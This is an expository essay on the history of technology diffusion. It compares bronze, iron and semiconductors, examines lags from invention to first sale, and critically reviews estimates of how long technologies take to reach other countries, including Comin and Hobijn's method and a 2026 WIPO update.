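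Noyce's version used the planar process, which his colleague Jean Hoerni had just developed. In this process, a protective layer of oxide covers a flat silicon wafer. Workers etch openings in the oxide, alter the silicon underneath, and deposit metal on top to connect the parts, treating every device on the wafer at the same time. Langlois thinks the planar process may have been a bigger breakthrough than the integrated circuit, because the industry spent the following decades improving it.

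Early integrated circuits went into military and aerospace computers, where saving weight justified the price. Makers of large computers adopted them later in the 1960s. In 1971 Intel began selling the microprocessor, which put a computer's central processing unit on a single chip. Around 2000, half of American homes had a computer.

### Falling costs and the missing end point

The planar process kept making transistors cheaper because the cost of processing a wafer depends little on how many transistors it holds. Fitting twice as many on a wafer cuts the cost of each by about half. Langlois reports that the number of transistors on a chip rose from 10 to 4,000 in the industry's first decade, to more than 500,000 in its second and to 100 million in its third, while the average cost of processing a chip hardly changed. That is about 23 doublings in 30 years, or one every 15 to 16 months.

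Gordon Moore, who co-founded Fairchild and Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and later changed this to every two years. In 1975 he calculated that chips had become 65,000 times more complex since the first planar transistor. He attributed a factor of 640 to larger chips and finer detail, which leaves a factor of about 100 for other improvements.

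Each fall in cost attracted buyers who had found the previous price too high. When transistors cost several dollars each, a hearing aid with a few of them could sell, but a home computer with thousands could not. Computer memory cost about one cent per bit in 1974 and a thousandth of a cent in 1985. Cheaper chips led people to buy more computers, and computer makers' orders encouraged chip makers to cut costs further. By 2015, according to Hoeren and colleagues, growth in demand had shifted to cars and wireless devices.

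Sales have therefore never settled at a ceiling. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan puts the world market at $100 million in 1957 and $10 billion in 1979, and Hoeren and colleagues estimate $347 billion for 2015, all without adjusting for inflation. Without a ceiling, semiconductors as a whole have no growth duration. One can calculate it for a single product, such as the home computer, but the result depends on which product one chooses.

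Iron has the same problem. People were still finding major new uses for it, including railways, more than two thousand years after it became common in the Near East. Archaeologists get a finite duration for iron because they stop counting when most tools and weapons are made of it. The closest equivalent for semiconductors is the point at which transistors had mostly replaced vacuum tubes in new equipment, around 1970. That was about 20 years after transistors went on sale and 30 years before half of American homes had a computer.

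### How quickly other countries began production

In *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), the economist John Tilton measured how long new semiconductor devices, most of them American, took to go into production in other countries. He counted from the first commercial production anywhere to the first in the country concerned, so his lags leave out the years between invention and first sale. Earlier diffusion research had mostly followed technologies within the United States, and McNicol (1974), in *Book Reviews*, considered the international comparison the book's main novelty.

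Japanese firms took 2.5 years on average for devices introduced between 1953 and 1968. Individual firms ranged from 1.6 years for Sony to 4.8 for Fujitsu. Newcomers to electronic components took only slightly longer on average (2.7 years) than established tube makers (2.4 years).

*Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry* (Lake, 1976) recorded when each firm began selling new devices in Britain. Across 20 devices, the first firm started an average of 1.4 years after the American launch, and half the firms that eventually sold a device had started within 3.2 years. Because the firms included American subsidiaries and exporters, these figures measure how soon British customers could buy a device, which was often sooner than British-owned firms could make one.

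Making one transistor was much easier than making thousands. Within six weeks of Bell Labs' announcement in mid-1948, three British companies had each built a working copy, but commercial production in Britain did not begin until 1952. Silicon transistors were even harder to make, and the first type took 3.8 years to reach the British market, compared with 1.25 years for the original germanium type.

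Most of these lags would probably have been longer if AT&T had kept the transistor to itself. *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) describes how AT&T published its methods, licensed its patents widely and let other firms visit its plants. AT&T expected to gain more from other firms' improvements than it would lose by giving up a monopoly. One of its vice presidents said that "we couldn't make all the technical contributions". Pressure from American antitrust authorities also encouraged the policy. Forecasters should be careful about applying Tilton's lags to a technology whose owners have no such reasons to share it.

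Openness helped some followers overtake the leader. Japan made 86 million transistors in 1959, only eight years after commercial production began in America. That made it the world's largest producer, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*.

The lags were short but did not get shorter. Lake examined 12 major devices from 1950 to 1975. Throughout the period, the first three British-based firms to sell each device followed the American launch by about two years on average. British firms became slightly quicker relative to the American firms selling in Britain, but they offered a shrinking share of the product range.

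A short lag also did not guarantee that a device would become important. The tunnel diode, a very fast switch that Leo Esaki developed at Sony in 1957, reached Britain in just over two years. Fifteen firms sold it there, but competing technologies soon overtook it.

### The three materials under matched definitions

Semiconductors took 50 years if the count begins when the first transistors went on sale. The estimate of decades for semiconductors, like the estimate of centuries for iron, depends on starting the count late. The table applies the same stages to all three materials.

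| Interval | Bronze | Iron | Semiconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence to first practical use | 1,650 years: Balkan objects (c. 4650 BC) to regular use in West Asia (c. 3000 BC) | 800 years: first smelting (c. 2000 BC) to expansion in the Near East (c. 1200 BC) | About 30 years: Braun's rectifier (1874) to radio detectors (c. 1905) |
| First practical use to general use | 1,500–1,700 years: to full adoption in the Aegean and Egypt (c. 1500–1300 BC) | 600 years: to wide use in the Near East (c. 600 BC) | About 95 years: to computers in half of US homes (c. 2000) |
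| Arrival in a region to general use there | About 100 years: Britain (c. 2200–2100 BC) | 200–350 years: Canaan (late twelfth to ninth century BC) | United States: about 95 years from crystal detectors, or 50 from transistors |

Adding the first two rows gives 3,150 to 3,350 years for bronze, 1,400 for iron and about 125 for semiconductors. On this definition, the time to exploit a new material shrank by a factor of more than 2 from bronze to iron and by a factor of about 11 from iron to semiconductors, which still took more than a century.

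The wait for a first practical use shrank the most, by a factor of 55 from bronze to semiconductors, but its length depends heavily on what counts as a first occurrence. If the Balkan objects count even though they may have been accidents, semiconductors should perhaps be dated from 1833, when Michael Faraday noticed that silver sulphide conducts better as it gets hotter. The wait for semiconductors would then be about 70 years, and the factor would fall to 23. If iron were dated from the Egyptian beads of meteoritic metal, its wait would be 1,900 to 2,200 years, longer than that of bronze.

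The time from first practical use to general use fell by a factor of about 2.7 from bronze to iron and about 6 from iron to semiconductors. Part of the second fall comes from comparing areas of different sizes. The iron figure covers the whole Near East and the bronze figure an even larger area, while the semiconductor figure covers one rich country. Most of the world's households had no computer in 2000, so the worldwide time would be longer.

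The time a single region took to adopt a new material did not decline steadily. Canaan took at least twice as long to adopt iron as Britain took to adopt bronze. Americans took about as long to adopt semiconductors as the British had taken to adopt bronze four thousand years earlier, if we count from crystal detectors, and half as long if we count from the transistor. If general use means that transistors had replaced most vacuum tubes, Americans took only about 20 years, a fifth of the British time.

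But this regional comparison probably understates the change. Britain was adopting a proven material, whereas Americans had to develop much of semiconductor technology as they went. West Asia, which had to do the same with bronze, took about 800 years to go from using it regularly to making up to half of its metalwork from it, and only in some places. A forecaster can fairly conclude that people now turn a new material into something useful much faster than in the Bronze Age. There is weaker evidence that a society now switches to a proven material much faster.

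### Why three cases cannot establish a trend

Even if durations had no trend, three of them would come out in descending order one time in six. Being able to choose between several start and end points raises the chance of finding a descending series. People picked these three materials because each became important enough to name an age after, so the comparison leaves out materials that came to little or spread at some other speed.

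A larger problem is the gap between the cases. Suppose that the times from first practical use to general use are exactly right, at 1,600 years for bronze, 600 for iron and 95 for semiconductors. The number of times a duration has halved is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the old duration and the new one:

bronze to iron: log₂(1,600 / 600) ≈ 1.4 halvings in 1,800 years

iron to semiconductors: log₂(600 / 95) ≈ 2.7 halvings in 3,100 years

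Both work out at one halving every 1,200 years or so. If this rate continued, a technology that entered practical use in 2025, 120 years after the crystal detector, would reach general use in

95 × 2^(−120/1,200) ≈ 89 years

The next technology would indeed be faster, but only by six years in ninety-five.

The same three durations also fit a very different history, in which the time stayed at 600 years until 1800 and then began to halve at a steady rate. It would have had to halve 2.7 times in the 105 years to 1905, or once every 40 years, which happens to match the rate in Kurzweil's figures for the telephone and the Web. The technology of 2025 would then need only about 12 years. The three cases give no reason to prefer 12 years to 89, because none of them falls between the spread of iron and the nineteenth century.

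Even if a trend were well measured, its cause would still be uncertain, because so much else changed. The transistor had far more potential inventors and customers, since about 2.5 billion people were alive when it went on sale, compared with a few tens of millions when West Asian smiths began to use bronze regularly. Writing was new in 3000 BC and only a few scribes could use it, whereas more than half of the world's adults could read by 1950. Bronze Age merchants shipped tin thousands of kilometres, but a smith generally had to learn a technique from another smith. Bell Labs used a single symposium in April 1952 to teach companies from several countries how to make transistors. Organised research was also new, and it meant AT&T could pay physicists to look for something to replace the relay, years before it had anything to sell.

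These changes happened together, so we can't tell from three cases how much each one contributed. But a forecaster needs to know, because only some of them can continue. If the spread of literacy did most to shorten the time, it won't shorten it much further, since most adults can now read. If organised research did, the time could keep shrinking as long as research keeps expanding.

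## From invention to first sale

The telephone was first sold one year after its invention and the transistor after about four, but other inventions have taken half a century or more. In 1966 the US National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress reported in *Technology and the American Economy* that the average time from invention to first sale had fallen by more than half since the early twentieth century. If that is right, and if the average has kept falling, forecasters should expect recent inventions to reach the market within a few years.

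### What fills the interval

In the 1920s, oil refiners used heat and pressure to make petrol by cracking, which splits the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones. The French inventor Eugene Houdry instead used a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being changed by it, and first made petrol from heavy oil this way in 1927. According to Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Houdry needed money and set up a new firm with two oil companies in the early 1930s. The plant was hard to design because carbon built up on the catalyst and operators had to keep burning it off. The first commercial unit opened in 1936, nine years after Houdry had shown that the process worked. Enos estimates that the firm spent $11 million on the process, on top of the $3 million that Houdry and his associates had spent on the invention.

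Most technologies go through a sequence like the one in Titley and Warwick's *Understanding the UK Low Carbon Energy Innovation System* (2015), which runs from research to a pilot plant, then a full-scale demonstration, then sales to niche or subsidised markets. Many projects fail between applied research and commercial use, a gap that investors call the "valley of death". A full-scale demonstration costs far more than laboratory work, and private investors are reluctant to pay for it while they are unsure anyone will buy the product.

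Sometimes nobody is working on the invention for much of the interval. In 1929 the consultant W. W. Odell applied for a patent on running reactions in a fluidised bed, a mass of powder that behaves like a liquid when gas blows through it. A renewed application did not extend the idea to cracking until 1936. A group of companies that wanted to avoid Houdry's patents did most of the development between 1938 and 1942. The gestation lag was 13 years, of which the main development took about five.

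A technology's formative phase continues after its first sale. Bento and Wilson end the phase when the technology reaches about 10% of its eventual level of use, or when its largest units reach 10% of their eventual maximum capacity. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) reports that Bento and Wilson found shorter formative phases for technologies that could readily replace existing ones. Nuclear power also had a fairly short formative phase, because military demand for it was so strong during the Second World War.

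### A typical lag of eight years, with a long tail

Enos dated nine petroleum-cracking processes and 35 other innovations, ranging from the spinning jenny to the ballpoint pen. For the 35, he measured the lag from when the product was first conceived in roughly its commercial form to its first commercial use or sale. The mean lag was 13.6 years, but the median was 8. Freon refrigerants took one year, while the cotton picker took 53, the gyro-compass 56 and the fluorescent lamp 79. Those last three account for almost 40% of the sample's combined lag.

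Enos had reasoned that a launch requires many independent steps, such as finding capital, building a plant and hiring workers. If each takes a random amount of time, the total lags should follow a bell curve. They didn't, because their standard deviation was 16.3 years, larger than the mean, and a bell curve that wide would include many negative lags. One likely reason is that a single obstacle, such as a missing material or a lack of buyers, can delay an invention for longer than all the other steps combined. Someone forecasting from this sample should expect a lag of about eight years but allow a one-in-six chance of more than twenty.

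Enos thought that mechanical innovations reached the market soonest, then chemical and pharmaceutical ones, and electronic ones last. Klein (1977), in *From Invention to Commercialization*, cites a count of 20 major chemical innovations from the twentieth century, of which fewer than half took under ten years from conception to innovation. That count and most of Enos's dates come from the same collection of case histories, by John Jewkes and colleagues, so any errors in it affect both.

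### Lynn's evidence that the lag was shrinking

The Commission relied on Frank Lynn's study of 20 major innovations when it reported that the lag was falling. Lynn divided the lag into two parts. Incubation ran from the basic discovery until someone recognised its commercial potential and committed money to it. Commercial development ran from then until the product or process reached the market.

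| Period | Incubation (years) | Commercial development (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–44 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–64 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The total fell by 23 years, 21 of which came from shorter incubation. Companies apparently became quicker to see that a discovery could make money, but only slightly quicker to develop it once they had decided to. Lynn's trend therefore helps little in forecasting a technology that companies are already spending heavily to develop.

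The averages are also sensitive to single cases. Twenty innovations over three periods is about seven per period, so adding one case like the fluorescent lamp would raise a period's average by five to eight years. Some of the fall could also come from a changing mix of innovations. Consumer innovations averaged 20 years and industrial ones 34, so a complete switch from industrial to consumer innovations would by itself have cut the average by 14 years. Federally funded innovations averaged 19 years, against 31 for privately funded ones, and the federal government paid for much more research after 1945 than before 1920.

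The Commission was cautious about the figures of 37, 24 and 14 years. It endorsed none of the studies it had ordered and warned that a small number of cases could not be conclusive. A second study, by the economist Edwin Mansfield, found an average lag of about 14 years for 12 innovations in four industries. The Commission concluded that most discoveries that would matter to the economy within ten years were already in an identifiable stage of commercial development. That forecast depends on the lag being long, whether or not it was shrinking.

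### How a list of successes can create a trend

Right truncation is the loss of long durations from the data because slow cases have not finished when the data end. Enos's list shows how large the effect can be. The table gives average lags for his 30 innovations from after 1850, grouped once by year of invention and once by year of first sale.

| Year of invention | Mean lag (years) | Year of first sale | Mean lag (years) |
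|---|---|---|---|
| 1852–98 (8 innovations) | 33 | 1897–1914 (8 innovations) | 16 |
| 1900–29 (12) | 10 | 1918–32 (7) | 9 |
| 1930–45 (10) | 6 | 1935–53 (15) | 17 |

The lag seems to fall by four-fifths if you group the products by date of invention. But the latest first sale on the list was in 1953, so an invention from 1940 could appear only if it reached the market within 13 years, while one from 1890 had 63 years. The lag doesn't fall if you group the products by date of first sale, because this moves the fluorescent lamp and the cotton picker from the earliest group to the latest.

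The second grouping has the opposite bias, because the oldest of these 30 inventions dates from 1852. A product launched in 1900 could have a lag of at most 48 years, while one launched in 1940 could have a lag of up to 88. The real trend probably lies between those the two groupings show, but 30 cases are too few to find it. Enos's five eighteenth-century inventions, all textile machines or steam engines, had lags averaging 6.4 years, so his sample doesn't support a steady acceleration since the Industrial Revolution either.

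Truncation may have affected Lynn's results less. His sample covers innovations whose commercial development began between 1885 and 1950. If he also grouped them by the date development began, a long incubation would not have excluded any of them. But an innovation from the late 1940s still had to become "major" by the mid-1960s to be included, which favours those that companies developed and sold quickly.

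Any study of famous innovations also leaves out the failures. Edgerton (2008) points out that historians have written about the invention of only some of the technologies that later succeeded. A forecaster can use lags calculated from such histories to estimate how long a successful invention takes to reach its first sale, but not how likely a new invention is to go on sale at all.

### Mensch and the bunching of innovations

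In 1975 the economist Gerhard Mensch offered a different reason for lags to shrink. He argued that major innovations cluster in depressions. In good times investors avoid risky ventures, so inventions accumulate unused. When existing industries stagnate, investors become more willing to try something new. *Stalemate in Technology, 1925-1935* applies this idea to the Great Depression, which it attributes to an imbalance between innovations that rationalise production and innovations that expand it.

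Rothwell noted that inventions in Mensch's data were more spread out over time than innovations. Such bunching of innovations can make the gestation lag seem to shrink. Suppose that inventors come up with one product each in 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930, and that companies launch all four in 1935. The lags are 35, 25, 15 and 5 years. They shrink towards zero when plotted by year of invention, even though only investors' willingness to back the products changed. The lag would then jump up again, because companies would not launch new inventions until the next depression.

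Haustein and Neuwirth (1982) described recent studies of these waves in which inventions and innovations seemed to follow an accelerating schedule, but remarked that scientists like to draw curves even where there is nothing to see. Other critics included the economists John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete. Kleinknecht, in *Are There Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations*, defended part of the theory, finding very poor evidence of waves before the mid-nineteenth century but two waves of major innovations after it. *Long Waves, Technology Diffusion, and Substitution* finds weaker bunching than Mensch had thought. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, adds that economists disagree about whether the long economic cycles behind the theory exist, and that finding a fifty-year cycle takes at least one or two centuries of annual data. Two waves are too few to forecast a third, let alone to show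 that the lag is getting shorter with each wave.

### Choosing the year of invention

Solar power has a gestation lag of 37 years or more than 110, depending on which date counts as its invention. Gross and colleagues start in 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon solar cell, and stop in 1991, when the first commercial solar installations began supplying Germany's electricity grid. But researchers using selenium had established in the late 1870s that light can generate a current, and starting there adds about 75 years. The end date matters as much, because Bell Labs used silicon cells to power telephone lines in Georgia in 1955. If that counts as commercial use, it came one year after the 1954 cell.

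The later starting date is better for most forecasts, because nobody in the 1870s could have made silicon pure enough for Bell's cell. The choice is harder for the first commercial process for cracking heavy oil into petrol. William Burton introduced it in 1913, but it drew on an 1889 patent for cracking under pressure. Burton himself designed the equipment and decided to use only one part of the crude oil, in about 1910. Enos therefore lists two lags for this process, 24 years and 3, and two for another, 13 years and 3. The mean lag for his nine cracking processes is 12.1 years if the earlier invention is used in both cases, and 8.7 years if the later one is used.

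The gestation lag also leaves out any time when people could have invented something but didn't. In 1909, twenty years after the patent on pressure cracking, Joseph Adams, Jesse Dubbs and Carleton Ellis each came up with a way to crack oil continuously instead of in batches. Demand is a better explanation than the chemistry alone for why three people had the same idea in the same year. Refiners had used cracking to make kerosene since the 1860s, but Ford began producing the Model T in 1908, and cars needed petrol.

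Those twenty years are part of the gestation lag if pressure cracking is dated from 1889, but a delay before the invention if it is dated from 1909 or 1910. This choice affects how to read Lynn's results. Enos observed that by the 1940s company research departments had taken over much of the inventing in the oil industry. A department that works on problems its own company already wants to solve will have short incubation periods, because the demand comes before the invention. The gestation lag can then shrink even if people wait just as long as before for a solution to each problem.

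### Thirteen technologies from invention to widespread use

Gross and colleagues measured both the gestation lag and the time from then until widespread use. They dated invention to the first laboratory test and counted a technology as widespread once its use reached 20% of its peak, or of the latest figure if use was still growing. The 13 technologies took between 20 years (LCD televisions) and 69 years (cars in the United States) from invention to widespread use. The table gives the median for each stage, and the two medians need not add up to the median for the whole span.

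| Type of technology | Invention to first sale (years) | First sale to widespread use (years) | Whole span (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products with new markets: cars, cathode-ray televisions, cash machines, video recorders | 21 | 16.5 | 35.5 |
| Replacement products: mobile phones, LCD televisions, lithium-ion batteries, compact fluorescent bulbs, LED lights | 10 | 15 | 27 |
| Electricity generation: gas turbines, wind, nuclear, solar | 24 | 19 | 43 |
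| All 13 | 18 | 18 | 32 |

Replacement products differ from the rest mainly in having a shorter gestation lag. They can use existing shops, sockets and habits, so their makers have less to develop before selling them. Once on sale, they spread only slightly faster than consumer products with new markets. A short gestation lag doesn't guarantee quick adoption. Compact fluorescent bulbs went on sale 5 years after their invention but took another 27 to become widespread in Britain.

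Several of the durations depend on definitions. Cars took 69 years because Americans kept buying more of them as the population and incomes grew. Household vehicles peaked at 258 million in 2014, and Americans did not own a fifth of that number until 1954. LED lights, at 24 years, had not become widespread by the study's definition. The first sale can be as hard to date as the invention. Gross and colleagues use 1971 for British cash machines, but Barclays installed one in London in 1967. Using the earlier date would cut the gestation lag from seven years to three.

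### Unfinished technologies

The International Energy Agency avoids some of the problems with lists of successes by following technologies before anyone knows how they will turn out. Its *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) draws on a database of 640 energy technologies. About 40% of the almost 400 designs not yet on the market have moved up at least one stage since 2020, for example from a large prototype to a demonstration. Only 3% of all the technologies moved up two stages in five years.

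These figures allow a rough estimate of the time per stage. If every design had the same constant chance of moving up each year, then

yearly rate = −ln(1 − 0.40) / 5 ≈ 0.10

and the average wait would be 1/0.10, or about 10 years per stage. The IEA describes three steps between validating a concept and putting a product on sale, which would take about 30 years in total. That is longer than the median of 24 years for electricity generation in Gross and colleagues' study, as one would expect from a sample that includes designs that may never succeed. The real stages differ in length, so the estimate is useful only as a check on claims that energy technologies now reach the market in a few years.

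Technologies take even longer to progress once they are on sale. Only 20% of those on sale in 2020 have progressed since, which by the same calculation implies an average wait of about 22 years. About 115 technologies are for sale but hardly used, and almost 80 of them have been available for more than five years. The IEA mainly blames a lack of reliable demand. For instance, carbon capture equipment works, but polluters have little reason to buy it.

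### Where the interval has shortened

The evidence that the gestation lag has shortened is strongest for consumer products. In the study by Gross and colleagues, the three products invented before 1960 (cars, cathode-ray televisions and video recorders) took 19 to 26 years to reach the market, while the six invented since 1964 took 5 to 13. Truncation can't explain much of this gap, because even a product invented in 1979 had almost four decades to reach the market before the study ended.

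However, five of the six later products were replacements, and none of the earlier three were. The shorter lags may therefore reflect the type of product rather than the date, and there are too few cases to tell. Some of the later products also had a head start. Gross and colleagues date the compact fluorescent bulb to 1976, but fluorescent lamps had been on sale since 1938, so the bulb's five-year lag covers only the last step of a long development. The safest conclusion is that companies now bring new versions of familiar products to market quickly. Of the six, only cash machines, with a lag of seven years at most, suggest the same for new kinds of product, and their designers could borrow from existing ticket machines and sweet dispensers.

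Large industrial plants show no such change. The four cracking processes that refiners introduced in 1920–22 had an average lag of 10.5 years, and the four from 1936–50 averaged 10.8, counting from the earlier invention where Enos lists two. Gross and colleagues' four electricity generation technologies all date from between 1941 and 1957, so they can't show a trend. The IEA's figures give little sign that large energy projects have become quick since then.

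Batteries are the clearest exception within energy. The IEA now tracks 14 types, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and expects many of the new ones to be on sale soon. It attributes the speed of battery development partly to batteries being small, modular and easy to mass-produce, which lets makers test and revise a design many times. Forecasters can therefore estimate the gestation lag better from the size of what developers must build and test than from the year it was invented. A reasonable starting range is five to 13 years for a small product that replaces an existing one, and 18 to 37 years for a new kind of power station, if it succeeds at all.

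## Arrival in other countries

Bronze reached Britain about 800 years after West Asian smiths began to use it regularly. In the 1950s and 1960s, British customers could usually buy a new American semiconductor device within two years of its launch. Economists have tried to fill in the history between these cases by estimating adoption lags for dozens of technologies in more than a hundred countries. The average lag falls from more than a century for inventions of the late eighteenth century to a few years for the newest. This is the best evidence that any part of the time to exploit has shrunk, but most of the lags are estimates from a model, because nobody recorded when most technologies reached most countries.

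### Inferring an arrival date from a curve

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The data are yearly figures for how much of each technology a country used, such as tonnes of shipping or numbers of cars. These figures often begin after the technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the arrival date from the shape of the usage curve.

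In their model, a technology is a series of improving versions. A country has few versions when the technology first arrives, so each additional one makes a large difference. Later, one more version adds little. Use therefore grows quickly at first, and its growth then slows towards a steady rate. If growth is still slowing sharply in 1950, the technology must have arrived recently, and if growth is already steady, it must have arrived long before.

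In simplified form, the equation is

ln(use) = a + bt + c × ln(t − T) + terms for national income

Here t is the year, T is the year of arrival, a is the country's general level of use, b is the steady growth rate, and c sets the strength of the early burst. The income terms account for large, rich economies using more of most things. Comin and Hobijn first fitted the curve to American data, which gave them b and c for each technology. They assumed that these were the same everywhere and estimated only a and T for every other country. The adoption lag is T minus the year of invention.

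The burst adds c/(t − T) to the growth rate, so the speed at which this extra growth declines determines T, the arrival year. If the extra growth halves between 1950 and 1960, then (1960 − T)/(1950 − T) = 2, and the technology arrived in 1940. If it doesn't halve until 1980, the technology arrived in 1920. The level of use doesn't affect T, so a country with ten times as many ships as its neighbour can have the same arrival date.

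In a 2008 draft of the paper, where the mean lag was 47 years, Comin and Hobijn illustrate the method with steam and motor ships, which they date from an American patent of 1788. They estimate that these ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Mitsubishi was already running a steamship business in the 1870s, so the Japanese date is not when the first steamship arrived. The model also fits Japan badly, explaining only 14% of the variation, because it can't account for the destruction of almost the whole merchant fleet in the Second World War. A mean lag of 45 years therefore means that use grew, on average, as if each technology had arrived 45 years after its invention, though some people in those countries probably had the technology much earlier.

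The method failed for about a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology that Comin and Hobijn tried. Some figures were too erratic to show a bend, and others began long after the technology had arrived. In some African countries, growth sped up instead of slowing, which Comin and Hobijn link to upheavals such as decolonisation and civil war. They discarded any estimate that put arrival more than ten years before the invention. This rule removes only estimates that are far too early, so it probably raises the average lag.

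In the draft, Comin and Hobijn found that the average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell by 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. The trend was almost the same for inventions before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology or post-war globalisation. They add that the trend can't continue forever. In later estimates, the internet, which they date from 1983, has a mean lag of 6 years. If the lag had kept falling by 4.3 years per decade from there, it would have reached zero for technologies invented in about 1997.

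The ranking of countries also changed. Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often received technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they received newer ones about as soon as rich countries. Sub-Saharan Africa got the telegraph 30 years later than the average country but the most recent technologies only one or two years later. A forecaster who expected past delays to continue would have been badly wrong about East Asia.

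### Arriving sooner but used less

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found a mean lag of 42 years. They compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with the rest. With each later year of invention, the lag was about 0.8% shorter in the Western group and about 1.1% shorter elsewhere. According to their fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 typically took 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach any other country. For one invented in 1980, the lags were 11 and 15 years, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 42 years to 4.

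The gap between how intensively Western and non-Western countries used new technologies widened over the same period. Comin and Mestieri measure intensity by the height of a country's curve, after allowing for income and the date of arrival. Their trend implies that non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, but one invented in 1980 only about 25% as intensively. Individual technologies vary widely around this trend. The gap might instead have opened in a single step around 1860, although Comin and Mestieri found that a steady widening fits better.

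This seems to conflict with Comin and colleagues' finding that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converge by about 4% a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. Both can be true because late starters partly catch up during their own early burst of growth, but the gap that remains afterwards is wider for newer technologies.

The time poorer countries take to exploit a technology has therefore probably shrunk by less than the adoption lag. Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the growing income gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century to differences in adoption lags, and the gap's further growth in the twentieth to differences in intensity of use.

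### The 2026 update

In 2026, three economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, updated these estimates. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, added solar power, wind power, electric vehicles and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G). It found a mean lag of 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. The table shows some of the results, including how many countries yielded a usable estimate out of the number tried.

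| Technology | Year of invention | Mean lag (years) | Usable estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles (cotton spinning) | 1779 | 117 | 25 of 34 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 38 of 63 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 | 29 of 68 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 49 of 139 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 of 121 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 of 62 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 | 21 of 26 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 of 64 |
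| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 32 of 53 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 of 45 |
| 2G | 1991 | 8 | 23 of 110 |
| 3G | 2001 | 7 | 43 of 87 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 32 of 54 |

Fink and colleagues summarise the trend with a regression on a technology's vintage, the year of its invention:

ln(lag) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (vintage − 1820)

The lag before a technology reaches a country is about 1.1% shorter for each year later the technology was invented, so it halves every ln(2)/0.0111 ≈ 62 years. Kurzweil's figures for the telephone and the Web imply a faster decline, with a halving every 40 years. In developing economies the lag falls by 1.2% per year of invention and halves every 57 years, while in advanced economies it falls by 0.7% and takes about a century to halve.

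The slow decline of lags in advanced economies may explain why Lake found no decrease between 1950 and 1975 in the time new semiconductor devices took to reach Britain. At 0.7% a year, a two-year lag would have fallen by only about four months over that period, too little to detect with 12 devices.

The paper's abstract states that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, but this doesn't match the paper's results. The only technologies invented after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with mean lags of 7 and 2 years. The 13 technologies invented since 1950 have an average lag of 17 years and a median of 14, while the 18 older ones have a median of 50. "Post-2000" in the abstract is probably an error for "post-1950". If so, the 15-year figure covers a group that includes kidney transplants and personal computers, and isn't the typical lag for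 a twenty-first-century invention.

The technology is a better predictor of the lag than the country. Differences between technologies alone account for 58% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries alone account for 28%. In the Bronze and Iron Ages, place seemed to matter more than the metal. Part of the contrast arises because the technologies in these data were invented over 230 years, so the differences between them include the downward trend in lags. But technologies invented at the same time also differ a great deal. Personal computers and electric vehicles are both dated to 1973, yet their lags are 14 and 37 years.

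### How reliable are the estimates?

Fink and colleagues kept only 57% of their 2,233 estimates, discarding those with an implausibly early arrival date or a lag that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Short lags fail the second test more easily than long ones. If an estimate is uncertain by two years either way, a lag of one year fails and a lag of 20 passes. This probably makes the newest lags look longer than they are, so the filter can't explain why they are so short. But some averages cover few of the countries that have the technology. For 2G, only 23 of 110 estimates survived.

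Even the usable estimates can differ by about a decade between studies that use much the same historical data and method. Comin and Mestieri put the mean lag at 130 years for spindles and 110 for ships, while Fink and colleagues put it at 117 and 119.

Some of the lags also depend on when data collection began. For tractors, which the study dates from 1892, the median and 99th percentile lags are both 69 years, so at least half of the countries appear to have received tractors in about 1961. Fertiliser, dated from 1910, has a median lag of 51 years, which also gives 1961, the first year in the United Nations' main series of farming statistics. Many of these countries had tractors well before then, so the estimated lag is too long.

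The same problem affects electric vehicles and mobile networks. Fink and colleagues' figures for electric vehicles begin in 2010, 37 years after the invention date they use, and the mean lag is also 37 years. Their figures for 2G, 3G and 4G begin 9, 6 and 3 years after invention, and the mean lags are 8, 7 and 2 years. New statistics sometimes begin because a technology has started to spread, so the match doesn't prove the lags wrong. But for these four technologies, the curve may add little to what one could guess from the first year of data.

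#### Three generations of one technology

The evidence for a recent acceleration comes entirely from mobile networks. Fink and colleagues find that the lag falls by 0.9% with each later year of invention for technologies invented before 1990, and by 5.7% for those invented since. The only technologies in the later group are 2G, 3G and 4G, which are successive upgrades of mobile phone networks. An operator introducing 4G already had masts, licences and customers. The fall in the lag from 8 years to 2 is good evidence of how quickly companies upgrade a network, but it doesn't show that unrelated inventions now arrive faster.

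The longer trend doesn't depend on these three upgrades. Comin and Mestieri included none of them, and the newest technology they studied was the internet. They still found that the arrival lag fell by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented.

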